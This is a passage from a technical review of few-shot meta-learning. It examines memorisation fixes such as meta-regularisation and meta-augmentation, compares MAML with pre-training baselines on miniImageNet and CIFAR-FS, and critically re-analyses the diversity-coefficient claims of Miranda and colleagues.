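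A variant penalises the information that the network's activations carry about the query image, but it sometimes failed to prevent memorisation on the pose tasks. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network computes the whole answer from memory and passes on only that answer, which takes very few bits.

They also derive the weight penalty from a bound on the error for new tasks. With $n$ training tasks, $K$ query examples per task and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the training error by

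$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D + \ln\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}},$$

where $D$ is the sum in the penalty and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For the pose benchmark, $n = 50$ and $K = 15$. Even with $D = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is 0.90 on a loss that can't exceed 1. The bound motivates the form of the penalty, but it guarantees almost nothing at this scale.

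The penalty reduced pose error from 5.39 to 2.26 for MAML and from 8.48 to 2.89 for the CNP. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86. The next table gives results on image benchmarks without label shuffling, all in per cent.

| Benchmark | MAML, training tasks, before adaptation | MAML, new classes | Regularised MAML, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
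| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 99.2 | 7.8 | 83.3 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 45.1 | 50.7 | 94.1 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 99.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | 21.0 | 41.6 | 53.8 |

The 45.1% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 39 points, so some runs probably memorised and others didn't. In the last row, plain MAML's accuracy was close to chance before adaptation, so it hadn't memorised the class numbers. Regularisation still added 12 points, which suggests it also reduces some other kind of overfitting. The miniImageNet scores are modest, given that a nearest-neighbour baseline reached 41.1% and 51.0%.

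A version of the sine-wave tasks gives more direct evidence of how the penalty works. Yin and colleagues added an input that identified which of 20 training amplitudes a curve had, then made it random at test time. Plain MAML and the CNP relied on this input and generalised badly. With the penalty, the weights on that input shrank to nearly zero, and the networks inferred the amplitude from the support set instead.

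### Later fixes and stronger baselines

Rajendran and colleagues change the tasks instead of the network. Their method, meta-augmentation, adds the same random shift to every angle in a task, in both the support and query sets. One image can then have several correct answers, so the model has to infer the shift from the support set. They prove that if the image and the shifted label together determine the original label and the shift, the uncertainty about the label given the image grows by exactly the entropy of the shift, which is two bits for four equally likely shifts.

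MAML could not fit even the training tasks when the noise was drawn from the whole circle, so Rajendran and colleagues limited it to shifts of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the largest of which is 27 degrees. A network that memorised the reference directions and ignored these shifts would add only about 0.08 to its squared error, so the incentive to use the support set is small.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, object that a model can learn a constant shift by changing a single bias parameter, so it learns little new from the shifted tasks. This objection seems weaker for pose prediction than for other problems, because the reference direction of a new object is itself an unknown constant. Their alternative, MetaMix, blends support and query examples, and their labels, in the outer-loop loss.

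Later studies also suggest that the original problem was smaller than it first appeared. In *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?*, Gao, Ziesche and colleagues (2022) repeated the pose comparison with five random seeds. The table gives mean squared error on new objects for the four studies.

| Study | Plain MAML | Regularised weights | Shifted angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 5.39 | 2.26 | – |
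| *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* | 3.74 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| Yao and colleagues | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.90 | 1.02 |

Meta-regularisation reduced the error by 3.1 in the original study, by 1.3 and 0.1 in the next two, and not at all in the last. Rajendran and colleagues traced part of this to weight decay in the original MAML baseline. Removing the weight decay alone lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74. Shifted angles helped in all three studies that tried them, although the improvement Yao and colleagues found is within their margin of error. For CNPs, Gao and colleagues found that meta-regularisation still cut the error from 5.28 to 2.96, but shifted angles cut it to 1.98.

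Squared error is also a flawed measure here because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it ignores that angles wrap around. If the true angle is 0 degrees, a prediction of 359 degrees counts as a worse mistake than a prediction of 180. Some of the error in every row may therefore come from the scoring.

Results on unshuffled Omniglot vary even more. For plain MAML on 20-way 1-shot tasks, Yin and colleagues report 7.8%, *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) reports 22.5%, and Yao and colleagues report 87.4%. Rajendran and colleagues reached 98.1% on the easier 5-way version by keeping the model with the best validation accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' training curves, validation accuracy rises, then falls as memorisation sets in, so differences in stopping point probably explain part of the spread. Permanent labels make memorisation possible,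 but how much it harms accuracy depends on the training procedure.

Pan and colleagues add a loss term that pushes the adapted parameters of different tasks apart, reasoning that memorisation leaves them almost identical. This raised accuracy from 22.5% (standard deviation 16 points) to 58.4% (14 points). Other settings gave accuracies from 24% to 42%, so the method needs careful tuning. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) removes the parameters that carry the most memorised information, refits the remaining network to the support set, and adds the resulting gradients to the outer-loop update.

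Shuffling still looks like the better choice where it is possible. On unshuffled 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, Yao and colleagues raised MAML's accuracy from 32.9% to 39.3% with MetaMix and a second technique that swaps features between classes. In the experiments of Rajendran and colleagues, MAML reached 46.0% on ordinary shuffled tasks without any added method.

More training tasks may also reduce the need for a fix. Gao and colleagues built a larger pose benchmark, with 1,350 training objects instead of 50, and used a loss that treats 359 and 0 degrees as neighbours. Without regularisation or shifted angles, a CNP that uses attention to weight the support examples had an error of 8.2 degrees on new objects from the training categories and 9.1 degrees on new categories. With meta-regularisation, the error on the training categories was 8.9 degrees. The CNP may have used the support set because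 1,350 reference directions are harder to store than 50, though the better loss probably helped too. Plain MAML did much worse on new objects from the training categories, with an error of 25.3 degrees, which meta-regularisation roughly halved to 13.2.

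## miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS: where pre-training caught up

Shuffled class numbers prevent the memorisation seen in pose prediction, but a network can still do well on miniImageNet mostly through good features, as Centroid Networks did. Pre-training also produces features, so it should do well on such tasks. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers disagreed about whether it does better than meta-learning. Besides miniImageNet, they often tested on CIFAR-FS, which randomly divides the 100 classes of small photographs in CIFAR-100 into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

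### Stronger baselines

Chen and colleagues ran pre-training and MAML on the same networks, from one with four convolutional layers (Conv-4) to ResNets with up to 34 layers. Their pre-training baseline fits only a new last layer to each task, and they use first-order MAML. The table gives percentage accuracy on 5-way miniImageNet tasks.

| Network | Pre-training, 1-shot | MAML, 1-shot | Pre-training, 5-shot | MAML, 5-shot |
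|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | 42.1 | 46.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Conv-6 | 45.8 | 51.0 | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-10 | 52.4 | 54.7 | 74.7 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 73.5 | 65.9 |

With one example per class, MAML beat pre-training on every network except ResNet-18. With five, the methods tied on the small networks and pre-training led by about eight points on the ResNets. The ResNets also received larger images, so depth may not explain the whole difference between the small networks and the ResNets.

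On CUB, the bird dataset, MAML with ResNet-18 reached 83.5% in the 5-shot case, compared with 82.9% for pre-training. Something about miniImageNet must therefore contribute to the gap there, even if MAML is also hard to train on deep networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that miniImageNet's test classes differ more from its training classes than one bird species does from another.

Small networks also did better with a different last layer. A variant called Baseline++ scores an image by the cosine similarity between its features and a learned vector for each class, which draws the features of images in the same class closer together. With Conv-4, it reached 48.2% on 1-shot miniImageNet and 66.4% on 5-shot, ahead of MAML on both.

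Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, used a much larger network, WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters. They fine-tune all of it on each new task, starting the new last layer from the normalised average output for each class. A second version, transductive fine-tuning, also uses the query images, though not their labels. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} -\log p(y\mid x) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{x\in Q} H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

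where $N_s$ and $N_q$ are the numbers of support and query images. The first term is the usual loss on the support set $S$. The second is the entropy of the predictions on the query set $Q$, and lowering it pushes the network towards a confident answer for each query image.

Tian and colleagues instead froze the network. They also added self-distillation, which trains a second network of the same design on the same images, using both the true labels and the first network's predicted probabilities as targets. These probabilities contain information that a single label lacks, for example that a goat looks more like a horse than like an airplane.

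The next table compares these results with the published scores of MAML and MetaOptNet. MetaOptNet is a meta-learning method that fits a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) to each task's features. All tasks are 5-way, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Network | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 4 layers, 32 filters | 48.7 | 63.1 | 58.9 | 71.5 |
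| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Dhillon and colleagues, fine-tuned | WRN-28-10 | 57.7 | 78.2 | 68.7 | 86.1 |
| Same, transductive | WRN-28-10 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, frozen | 4 layers, 64 filters | 55.3 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 78.7 |
| Same | ResNet-12 | 62.0 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 86.0 |
| Same, distilled | ResNet-12 | 64.8 | 82.1 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

### How much of the lead came from the network

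Tian and colleagues concluded that their baseline outperforms the best meta-learning methods, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest when both methods use the same network. With ResNet-12 and no distillation, the baseline and MetaOptNet are within two points of each other in all four comparisons. MetaOptNet is slightly ahead with one example per class and slightly behind with five. The baseline leads in all four only after distillation, which MetaOptNet didn't use.

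The baseline's lead over MAML is much larger, at 13.3 points on 1-shot miniImageNet and 16.5 on 5-shot, but about half of it disappears when the baseline uses a four-layer network, as MAML does. Even that network has twice as many filters per layer as MAML's.

Dhillon and colleagues regrouped their results by network in an appendix. With four layers, transductive fine-tuning reached 50.5% on 1-shot miniImageNet, less than two points above MAML. With ResNet-12 it reached 62.4%, about the same as MetaOptNet on a slightly wider network. Its clear lead on this benchmark therefore depended on the larger WRN-28-10. It also depended on the query images, since ordinary fine-tuning of WRN-28-10 scored five points below MetaOptNet. A method that uses the query images together has information that a method classifying them one at a time lacks, though a single query image per class produced most of the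 gain.

The details of pre-training also greatly affect the baseline's accuracy. On 1-shot miniImageNet, using a network with four layers of 64 filters, Chen and colleagues measured 42.1% for the baseline, Dhillon and colleagues measured 49.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, and Tian and colleagues measured 55.3%. This 13-point spread is larger than any difference between pre-training and MAML in the first table. Some of it comes from how the last layer uses the features. On ResNet-12, Tian and colleagues gained 2.8 points just by scaling every feature vector to the same length before fitting the classifier.

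It is less clear whether freezing the network helps. Tian and colleagues froze a WRN-28-10 and got 61.1% in the 1-shot case, against 57.7% with fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning on so few images does harm. Dhillon and colleagues, who also trained on the validation classes, found that freezing lowered the accuracy of their transductive method from 68.1% to 58.4%. The results may differ because five labelled images are too few to improve 36 million parameters without the 75 unlabelled images that the transductive method also uses.

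To find out why such simple training works, Tian and colleagues also replaced the single 64-way problem with many smaller classification problems that shared a network but had separate last layers. 1-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. Few-shot classification tasks are unusual because experimenters can merge them into one harder problem, which forces the network to separate every class from every other. But class labels aren't essential for good features. A ResNet-50 trained without labels reached 73.9% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 73.8% when trained with them, although the version without labels was 1.5 points worse on 1-shot tasks.

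Dhillon and colleagues presented their results as evidence about the limits of the benchmarks, and Tian and colleagues noted that MAML might still be preferable in other areas, such as reinforcement learning. Neither group treated its results as a general case against meta-learning.

### Freezing the network during adaptation

If performance on these benchmarks depends mainly on good features, MAML should also succeed through its features. The freezing test by Raghu and colleagues supports this. When they blocked adaptation in every layer except the last, accuracy fell by about two points at most. In the 5-shot case, most of that loss appeared only when they froze the third layer.

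They also compared each layer's outputs before and after ordinary adaptation using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of the two sets of outputs that correlate best and averages the correlations. The similarity was above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the last layer. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the early layers need to adapt during training, which freezing them at test time can't show. Their algorithm, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), adapts only the last layer during both training and testing. It reached 46.7% on 1-shot and 61.5% on 5-shot miniImageNet, compared with 46.9% and 63.1% for MAML, and each training step ran 1.7 times as fast. They then removed the last layer after training and classified each query image by the similarity of its features to those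 of the support images. This version scored 48.0% and 62.2% without taking any gradient steps on a new task.

On miniImageNet, MAML's initialisation already contains features that separate unfamiliar classes, and adaptation does little more than match each class to its label number. But the test classes come from the same collection as the training classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether those features would be enough for classes from a different collection.

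Pre-training also doesn't necessarily learn features as good as MAML's. Using the same similarity rule, Raghu and colleagues found that features from ordinary classification training scored only 39.7% in the 1-shot case and 54.4% in the 5-shot case, while MAML's scored 48.4% and 61.5%. The similarity rule may explain much of the 5-shot difference, and so part of the apparent conflict with the strong baselines. With their own pre-trained Conv-4 features, Chen and colleagues got 56.7% in the 5-shot case using a nearest-neighbour rule and 62.5% by fitting a new last layer. Pre-trained features may contain the information needed to separate new classes without placing images of the same class close together. In the 1-shot case, fitting a layer was no better than the nearest-neighbour rule, and MAML kept its lead over the plain baseline on small networks in both studies.

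### When the test classes come from another dataset

Chen and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on miniImageNet and tested it on birds. In the 5-shot test, pre-training reached 65.6% accuracy and MAML 51.3%. Pre-training's lead grew from roughly zero when both training and test classes were birds, to 8.6 points within miniImageNet, to 14.2 points when training on miniImageNet and testing on birds.

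Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn, in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, attribute this to the methods' different objectives. Pre-training minimises the error before adaptation, while MAML minimises only the error after it. Reptile, a simpler method that moves the initialisation towards the adapted parameters of each training task, falls between them because its objective includes the error at every step.

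On this account, MAML specialises in adapting quickly to tasks like those it trained on. Huisman and colleagues found that this specialisation depends on the learned last layer and on the noise from training with very few examples. They also found that pre-trained features are more varied and better at separating classes than those of MAML or Reptile. When a new task is unlike the training tasks, fast adaptation helps less, and the pre-trained baseline can draw on a wider range of features.

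MAML's deficit probably came partly from adapting too little, as well as from its features. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 adaptation steps on each new task, as many as they used to fit the baseline's last layer, its accuracy on birds improved considerably.

A change of dataset doesn't always favour pre-training. After training on Omniglot characters without the Latin alphabet, MAML reached 72.0% on 1-shot tasks with handwritten digits and Latin letters, compared with 63.9% for the baseline. Chen and colleagues suspect the baseline overfitted because they used no data augmentation here.

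### The same network and optimiser

In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda and colleagues argued that the case for pre-training rested on unfair comparisons. They compared it with MAML using the same network and optimiser (Adam) for both methods, and trained until the training curves levelled off. They ran this comparison on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, once with MAML's original small network and once with ResNet-12.

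On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet with the small network, MAML with its own five-step adaptation reached 62.4% ± 1.64 accuracy, and pre-training with a new last layer reached 60.1% ± 1.37. Because these 95% confidence intervals overlap, Miranda and colleagues call the methods statistically equivalent. They report the same result for every other combination of network and benchmark except one, in which pre-training did worse.

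However, overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence. The difference is 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 if the two estimates are independent, which slightly favours MAML. The intervals also come from about 100 test tasks and don't appear to include variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the difference. A claim of equivalence would need a stated margin, such as three points, and an interval for the difference that lies within it. The data do show that pre-training had no advantage under these conditions.

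Equal conditions can also favour one method. Miranda and colleagues chose Adam partly because MAML is often unstable with plain stochastic gradient descent, the optimiser that Tian and colleagues used for their baseline. With that optimiser and twice as many filters, a four-layer baseline had reached 71.6% on the same kind of task, 11 points more than Miranda and colleagues' pre-trained network. The wider layers may account for much of this gap, but the comparison may also have used a weak version of pre-training. The conditions weren't fully equal either. With ResNet-12 on miniImageNet, for example, pre-training used a schedule that lowered the learning rate over time, but MAML didn't.

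The small pre-trained network took about three hours to train on one GPU, while MAML took about 30 hours on four. If the GPUs were comparable, MAML used roughly 40 times as much GPU time to reach a similar accuracy.

Miranda and colleagues also tested whether the tie depends on network size. Huisman and colleagues expect MAML to have an advantage in small networks, which lack the capacity to store useful features for every class, and the 1-shot results of Chen and colleagues loosely fit that expectation. But when Miranda and colleagues varied the number of filters per layer from 4 to 32, the two methods performed similarly at every size, including four filters, where they had expected the largest gap.

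The two networks had similar accuracy but different features. Their outputs were compared at each layer using four distance measures, including CCA. The distance grew with depth through the convolutional layers, where it was far larger than the change that adaptation makes to a MAML network. It then fell sharply at the last layer, to about zero on one measure. The near-zero value doesn't mean that the two networks give the same answers, because measures based on CCA ignore any linear remixing of the outputs. Even so, we can't infer from few-shot accuracy which features an initialisation contains, because quite different features can produce about the same score.

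### The diversity coefficient

Miranda and colleagues proposed that the methods tie because the tasks in these benchmarks are too alike. To measure this, they defined the diversity coefficient, the average distance between pairs of tasks, using an existing method called Task2Vec that represents each task as a list of numbers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose one fixed network, called the probe network, and fit a new last layer to the task.
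2. Measure how sensitive the predictions are to each weight $w_j$ of the probe network. This is the average squared derivative
$$F_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x,w)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2\right],$$
with images $x$ from the task and labels $y$ drawn from the network's own predictions. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.
3. Use the list of all these values as the task's vector $u$.
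4. For each pair of tasks, compute the cosine distance $1 - \frac{u_1\cdot u_2}{\lVert u_1\rVert\,\lVert u_2\rVert}$, and average over the pairs.

Two tasks are close if their predictions depend on the same weights in similar proportions. The probe network has to stay fixed, because otherwise a distance could reflect a difference between networks. Miranda and colleagues sampled 500 five-class tasks from each benchmark, with 20 images per class, which gives $500 \times 499 / 2 = 124{,}750$ pairs per benchmark.

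| Probe network | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| ResNet-18, random weights | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-34, random weights | 0.062 | 0.064 |

The reported margins of error are around 0.00002, but changing the probe network moves the miniImageNet diversity value by up to 0.055. It can also reverse the order of the benchmarks, since miniImageNet has the higher value with the pre-trained probes and CIFAR-FS does with the random ones.

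### Is a coefficient of 0.06 to 0.12 low?

Miranda and colleagues call these values low because cosine distance ranges from 0 to 1. This is a weak reason, because the realistic maximum must be well below 1. The entries of $u$ are averages of squares, so none is negative, and two tasks can be at distance 1 only if no weight matters to both. This is hardly possible when one network processes photographs for both tasks, since its early layers affect every prediction. Finding out how far below 1 the realistic maximum is would require measuring other benchmarks with the same probe network.

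Values from different probe networks aren't comparable. In the same paper, a synthetic benchmark whose classes are almost identical scored 0.247 with a small random probe, more than twice the highest value for miniImageNet.

The result also depends on how diversity is defined. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021), an earlier version of the work, measured it as the distance between a fixed network's outputs on the images of two tasks. In all 24 combinations of three networks, two layers and four distance measures, miniImageNet's diversity was zero to about seven decimal places. The accuracy results were the same as in the 2022 paper. Because the tasks contain different images, values this close to zero more likely mean that the measure failed to detect the differences than that there were none.

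Another problem with using the coefficient to predict when tasks need adaptation is that it takes almost no account of how classes are numbered. Renumbering the same five classes doesn't change how sensitive the predictions are to the weights below the last layer, so two tasks that differ only in their numbering have essentially the same vector. Yet a fixed function is useless on these benchmarks because the numbering changes between tasks. Miranda and colleagues prove that when the distance between tasks is exactly zero, pre-training, meta-learning and a fixed model without adaptation all give the same predictions under squared error. On miniImageNet an unadapted MAML network scores 20%, no better than guessing, so the proof doesn't apply to these tasks even approximately. The coefficient may still measure how far one set of features can serve every task, which is a narrower property.

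Even if miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS both have low diversity, comparing them can't show that low diversity causes the tie between pre-training and meta-learning, because neither diversity nor the outcome varies much between them. The two benchmarks also share other properties, including 64 training classes with 600 images each, a random split into training and test classes, and class labels that stay the same across tasks, which pre-training can use. Any of these could explain why pre-training matches meta-learning, and some researchers object that the fixed labels give pre-training an unfair advantage.

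When Miranda and colleagues varied the diversity of their synthetic tasks, pre-training pulled ahead of MAML as diversity rose. Testing whether diversity matters for real images requires benchmarks that differ widely in diversity but are otherwise similar.

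## Does task diversity predict the winner? A comparison across 21 datasets

In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda and colleagues extended the comparison of MAML and pre-training to 21 datasets, 20 of images and one of text, to test whether diversity determines which does better. They concluded that, on average, pre-training does better when diversity is low and MAML does better when it is high, but their tables support this only weakly.

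Besides miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, the image datasets include FC100 (another few-shot version of CIFAR-100), tieredImageNet (a larger selection from ImageNet), and collections of aircraft, birds, flowers, textures and abstract art. To obtain higher diversity, Miranda and colleagues merged two to five datasets into one. They also used the ten-part Meta-Dataset. In the text experiment, which used the language model GPT-2, they found no difference between the methods.

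On most datasets both methods used a ResNet-12 with 1.4 million parameters, and MAML took five or ten gradient steps at test time. Miranda and colleagues measured diversity with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and set the threshold between low and high diversity at 0.146. They chose that value because it was close to the average and placed most of the large mergers in the high-diversity group.

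### Effect sizes and the one-point rule

Miranda and colleagues compared the methods by effect size, specifically Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of pre-training} - \text{mean accuracy of MAML}}{s}.$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of accuracy across test tasks. On miniImageNet, pre-training scored 71.9% and five-step MAML 68.5%, and $s$ was about 8 points, so $d = 0.41$. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The comparison uses $d$ because with enough test tasks even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, whereas $d$ doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

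Miranda and colleagues declared a winner only when $|d|$ exceeded $0.01/s$. Multiplying both sides by $s$ gives an equivalent rule, that the accuracies must differ by more than one percentage point. The standard deviation cancels, so the decision doesn't depend on the effect size. It also ignores sampling error. They accept that the threshold is arbitrary and defend it as the size of gain that machine-learning papers commonly report.

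One point is too small a threshold for these experiments. With 300 test tasks per method, $d$ has a margin of error of about ±0.16 if the two sets of tasks are independent, while the threshold on the merged datasets is between 0.05 and 0.06. On Meta-Dataset, pre-training's accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 77.5% across four comparisons that used two random seeds. For five of the merged datasets, Miranda and colleagues also report decisions based on confidence intervals, which show no difference in eight of ten comparisons. Under the one-point rule, eight of the same ten comparisons have a winner.

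### Recalculating the averages

The mean effect was 0.0909 in favour of pre-training at low diversity and 0.105 in favour of MAML at high diversity. Miranda and colleagues describe both effects as small. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), a study of crop classification, summarises the low-diversity result as pre-training "generally" outperforming MAML, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

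The published effect sizes are enough to check both averages. The calculations from here on are new and do not appear in the 2023 paper. A negative value means MAML was ahead.

There are 42 high-diversity comparisons. The one-point rule finds a winner in 24 of them, and their effect sizes add up to −2.510, which gives the published average of −0.105. The other 18 count as ties and don't enter that average, but their effect sizes add up to +1.047. Over all 42 comparisons, the mean is

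$$\frac{-2.510 + 1.047}{42} = \frac{-1.463}{42} \approx -0.035.$$

MAML's average advantage is therefore about a third of the published figure. Much of the change comes from Omniglot, where pre-training beat full (not first-order) MAML by $d$ = 0.577 and 0.468. Those gaps are under one percentage point of accuracy, but accuracy is close to 99% on nearly every task, so $s$ is tiny and $d$ is large. Without these two values, the mean is −0.063.

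The 42 comparisons are also far from independent. Five-step and ten-step MAML count separately, although they usually start from the same trained network. Eighteen comparisons use one merged dataset, because Miranda and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on it at eight widths. Pre-training scored 71.1% with 256 filters per layer but 65.3% with 512, the largest width. That drop looks like the result of a training run that went badly. The two comparisons at 512 filters add up to −0.717, about half of the net total.

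At low diversity, the published effect sizes average 0.103 over the decided comparisons, slightly more than the reported 0.0909. This average depends heavily on which version of MAML is used. On the nine low-diversity datasets that Miranda and colleagues tested with both versions, pre-training leads first-order MAML by 0.243 on average, while the average against full MAML is −0.024, a negligible lead for MAML. So pre-training's advantage at low diversity is mostly over first-order MAML, an approximation that needs less compute.

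### Diversity within each group

If diversity favours MAML, pre-training's lead should also shrink as diversity rises among the low-diversity datasets. The table lists all eleven in order of diversity, with the percentage accuracy of pre-training and of first-order MAML with five steps.

| Dataset | Diversity | Pre-training | MAML | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.106 | 75.5 | 77.9 | −0.27 |
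| FC100 | 0.107 | 43.8 | 45.8 | −0.25 |
| Aircraft | 0.110 | 59.2 | 65.9 | −0.67 |
| miniImageNet | 0.119 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.120 | 78.7 | 82.9 | −0.57 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.124 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 0.22 |
| Abstract art | 0.128 | 73.5 | 61.4 | 1.29 |
| Textures | 0.129 | 61.0 | 51.1 | 1.33 |
| Flowers + textures | 0.135 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 0.20 |
| Flowers | 0.138 | 92.8 | 85.6 | 1.22 |
| Flowers + aircraft | 0.141 | 72.7 | 74.5 | −0.11 |

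The trend is the opposite, with MAML winning on the three least diverse datasets and a correlation of +0.56 between diversity and pre-training's advantage. With only eleven datasets, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.87, so this could be chance. But the correlation is also positive with ten-step MAML (+0.58), with full MAML on the nine datasets that have it (+0.74), and when diversity is measured with a ResNet-34 instead (+0.51).

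The correlation is also positive among the nine high-diversity datasets, at about +0.4, but over all 20 image datasets it is −0.10, close to zero. Within each group, more diversity goes with a better result for pre-training, and only the step from the low-diversity group to the high-diversity group favours MAML. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it often arises because the groups differ in something besides the variable of interest.

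The effect sizes for individual datasets in the table also span a range of 2.0, about ten times the difference between the two groups' headline averages. Birds and miniImageNet have almost the same diversity but opposite winners. Aircraft, birds and flowers all require distinguishing between variants of one kind of object, but MAML wins on the first two and loses on flowers, so the winner does not depend simply on how finely a dataset divides its subject.

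In the 2023 results, the largest gaps between the methods occur at low diversity and most of the near-ties occur at high diversity. This pattern is also hard to reconcile with Miranda and colleagues' 2022 view that low diversity makes the methods tie.

### Omniglot on one side of the line

All nine datasets above the 0.146 line contain Omniglot's handwritten characters, and none of the eleven below it does. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from Omniglot as easily as from diversity.

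Adding Omniglot raises the coefficient, because a network trained on photographs responds very differently to drawings. But both methods score about 99% on Omniglot, so its tasks add almost nothing to the gap between them. Mixing these tasks with aircraft tasks, where accuracy is 60%, also makes accuracy vary more across tasks, which makes every effect size smaller. MAML's 4.2-point lead on birds has an effect size of 0.57, while its 5.1-point lead on one of the five-part mergers has an effect size of 0.29.

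A fairer test compares each merged dataset with its own parts. If merging had no effect and each part supplied an equal share of the test tasks, pre-training's lead on the merged dataset would equal its average lead on the parts. The next table gives both leads in percentage points, again for five-step MAML.

| Merged datasets | Diversity | Average lead on the parts | Lead after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
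| Flowers, textures | 0.135 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Flowers, aircraft | 0.141 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, flowers, aircraft, Omniglot | 0.170 | 0.3 | −5.1 |
| CIFAR-FS, aircraft, art, Omniglot | 0.173 | 0.8 | −3.3 |
| miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, art, Omniglot | 0.174 | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-FS, aircraft, flowers, textures, Omniglot | 0.177 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Aircraft, flowers, art, Omniglot | 0.179 | 3.2 | −1.6 |
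| Aircraft, flowers, textures, Omniglot | 0.186 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| miniImageNet, Omniglot | 0.188 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

Merging moved the result towards MAML in all nine cases, by 3.3 points on average. With ten-step MAML, it did so in eight of nine, by 2.1 points on average. This is the best support I find for the diversity claim in these data, but each individual shift has a margin of error of around three points, and the mergers share many parts.

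Even here, diversity may not be the cause. Merging adds classes and images while the network stays the same size. Pre-training's accuracy averaged 79.7% on miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, flowers, aircraft and Omniglot separately but was 71.3% on their merger, while MAML's fell much less, from 79.4% to 76.4%. Pre-training has to separate all the classes at once, so it may run out of capacity sooner than a method that separates five at a time. Merging flowers with textures also shrank pre-training's lead by five points, even though the merged dataset has a slightly lower diversity coefficient (0.135) than flowers alone (0.138).

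Longer training may have hurt pre-training as well. Miranda and colleagues trained every model to convergence, and on the two datasets where they plot validation loss, it rose over time for pre-training but stayed roughly flat for MAML. They read this as a sign that MAML overfits less. If so, stopping earlier could have helped pre-training. But one of the two datasets is textures, where pre-training won by ten points, so a rising loss doesn't reliably predict lower few-shot accuracy.

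### Gaussian classes

In the 2022 synthetic experiment, pre-training moved further ahead of MAML as diversity rose, the opposite of the 2023 headline result. Each class is a one-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation close to 1. The model receives ten numbers from each of five classes and must identify which class further numbers came from. Miranda and colleagues built seven benchmarks that differ only in how widely the class averages spread, from a standard deviation of 0.01 to one of 1,000. Across them, the diversity coefficient rose from 0.247 to 0.546.

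Unlike the comparison of real datasets, this design holds the number of classes and examples constant, but it changes difficulty along with diversity. With a spread of 0.01, the classes are practically identical and no method can do much better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the methods were bound to tie at the low end. With a spread of 1,000, two class averages typically lie hundreds of units apart while each class covers only a few units, so the tasks are easy in principle. Miranda and colleagues themselves note that more diverse classes are easier to tell apart here.

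The widest benchmarks may also be harder for MAML in particular. If the network receives the numbers unscaled, inputs in the hundreds or thousands can produce very large gradients, and a fixed step size that works for one task may overshoot on another. The coefficient barely changes over this range, rising only from 0.533 to 0.546 as the spread goes from 20 to 1,000. So the Gaussian tasks show that high diversity doesn't guarantee an advantage for MAML, but they don't establish that diversity itself helps pre-training.

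### Changing how tasks are drawn

Another approach is to keep the dataset fixed and change only how training tasks are sampled from it. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, tested eight sampling rules with six meta-learning methods. They had no pre-training baseline, so their results can't show whether meta-learning beats pre-training, but they can show whether MAML benefits from more varied training tasks.

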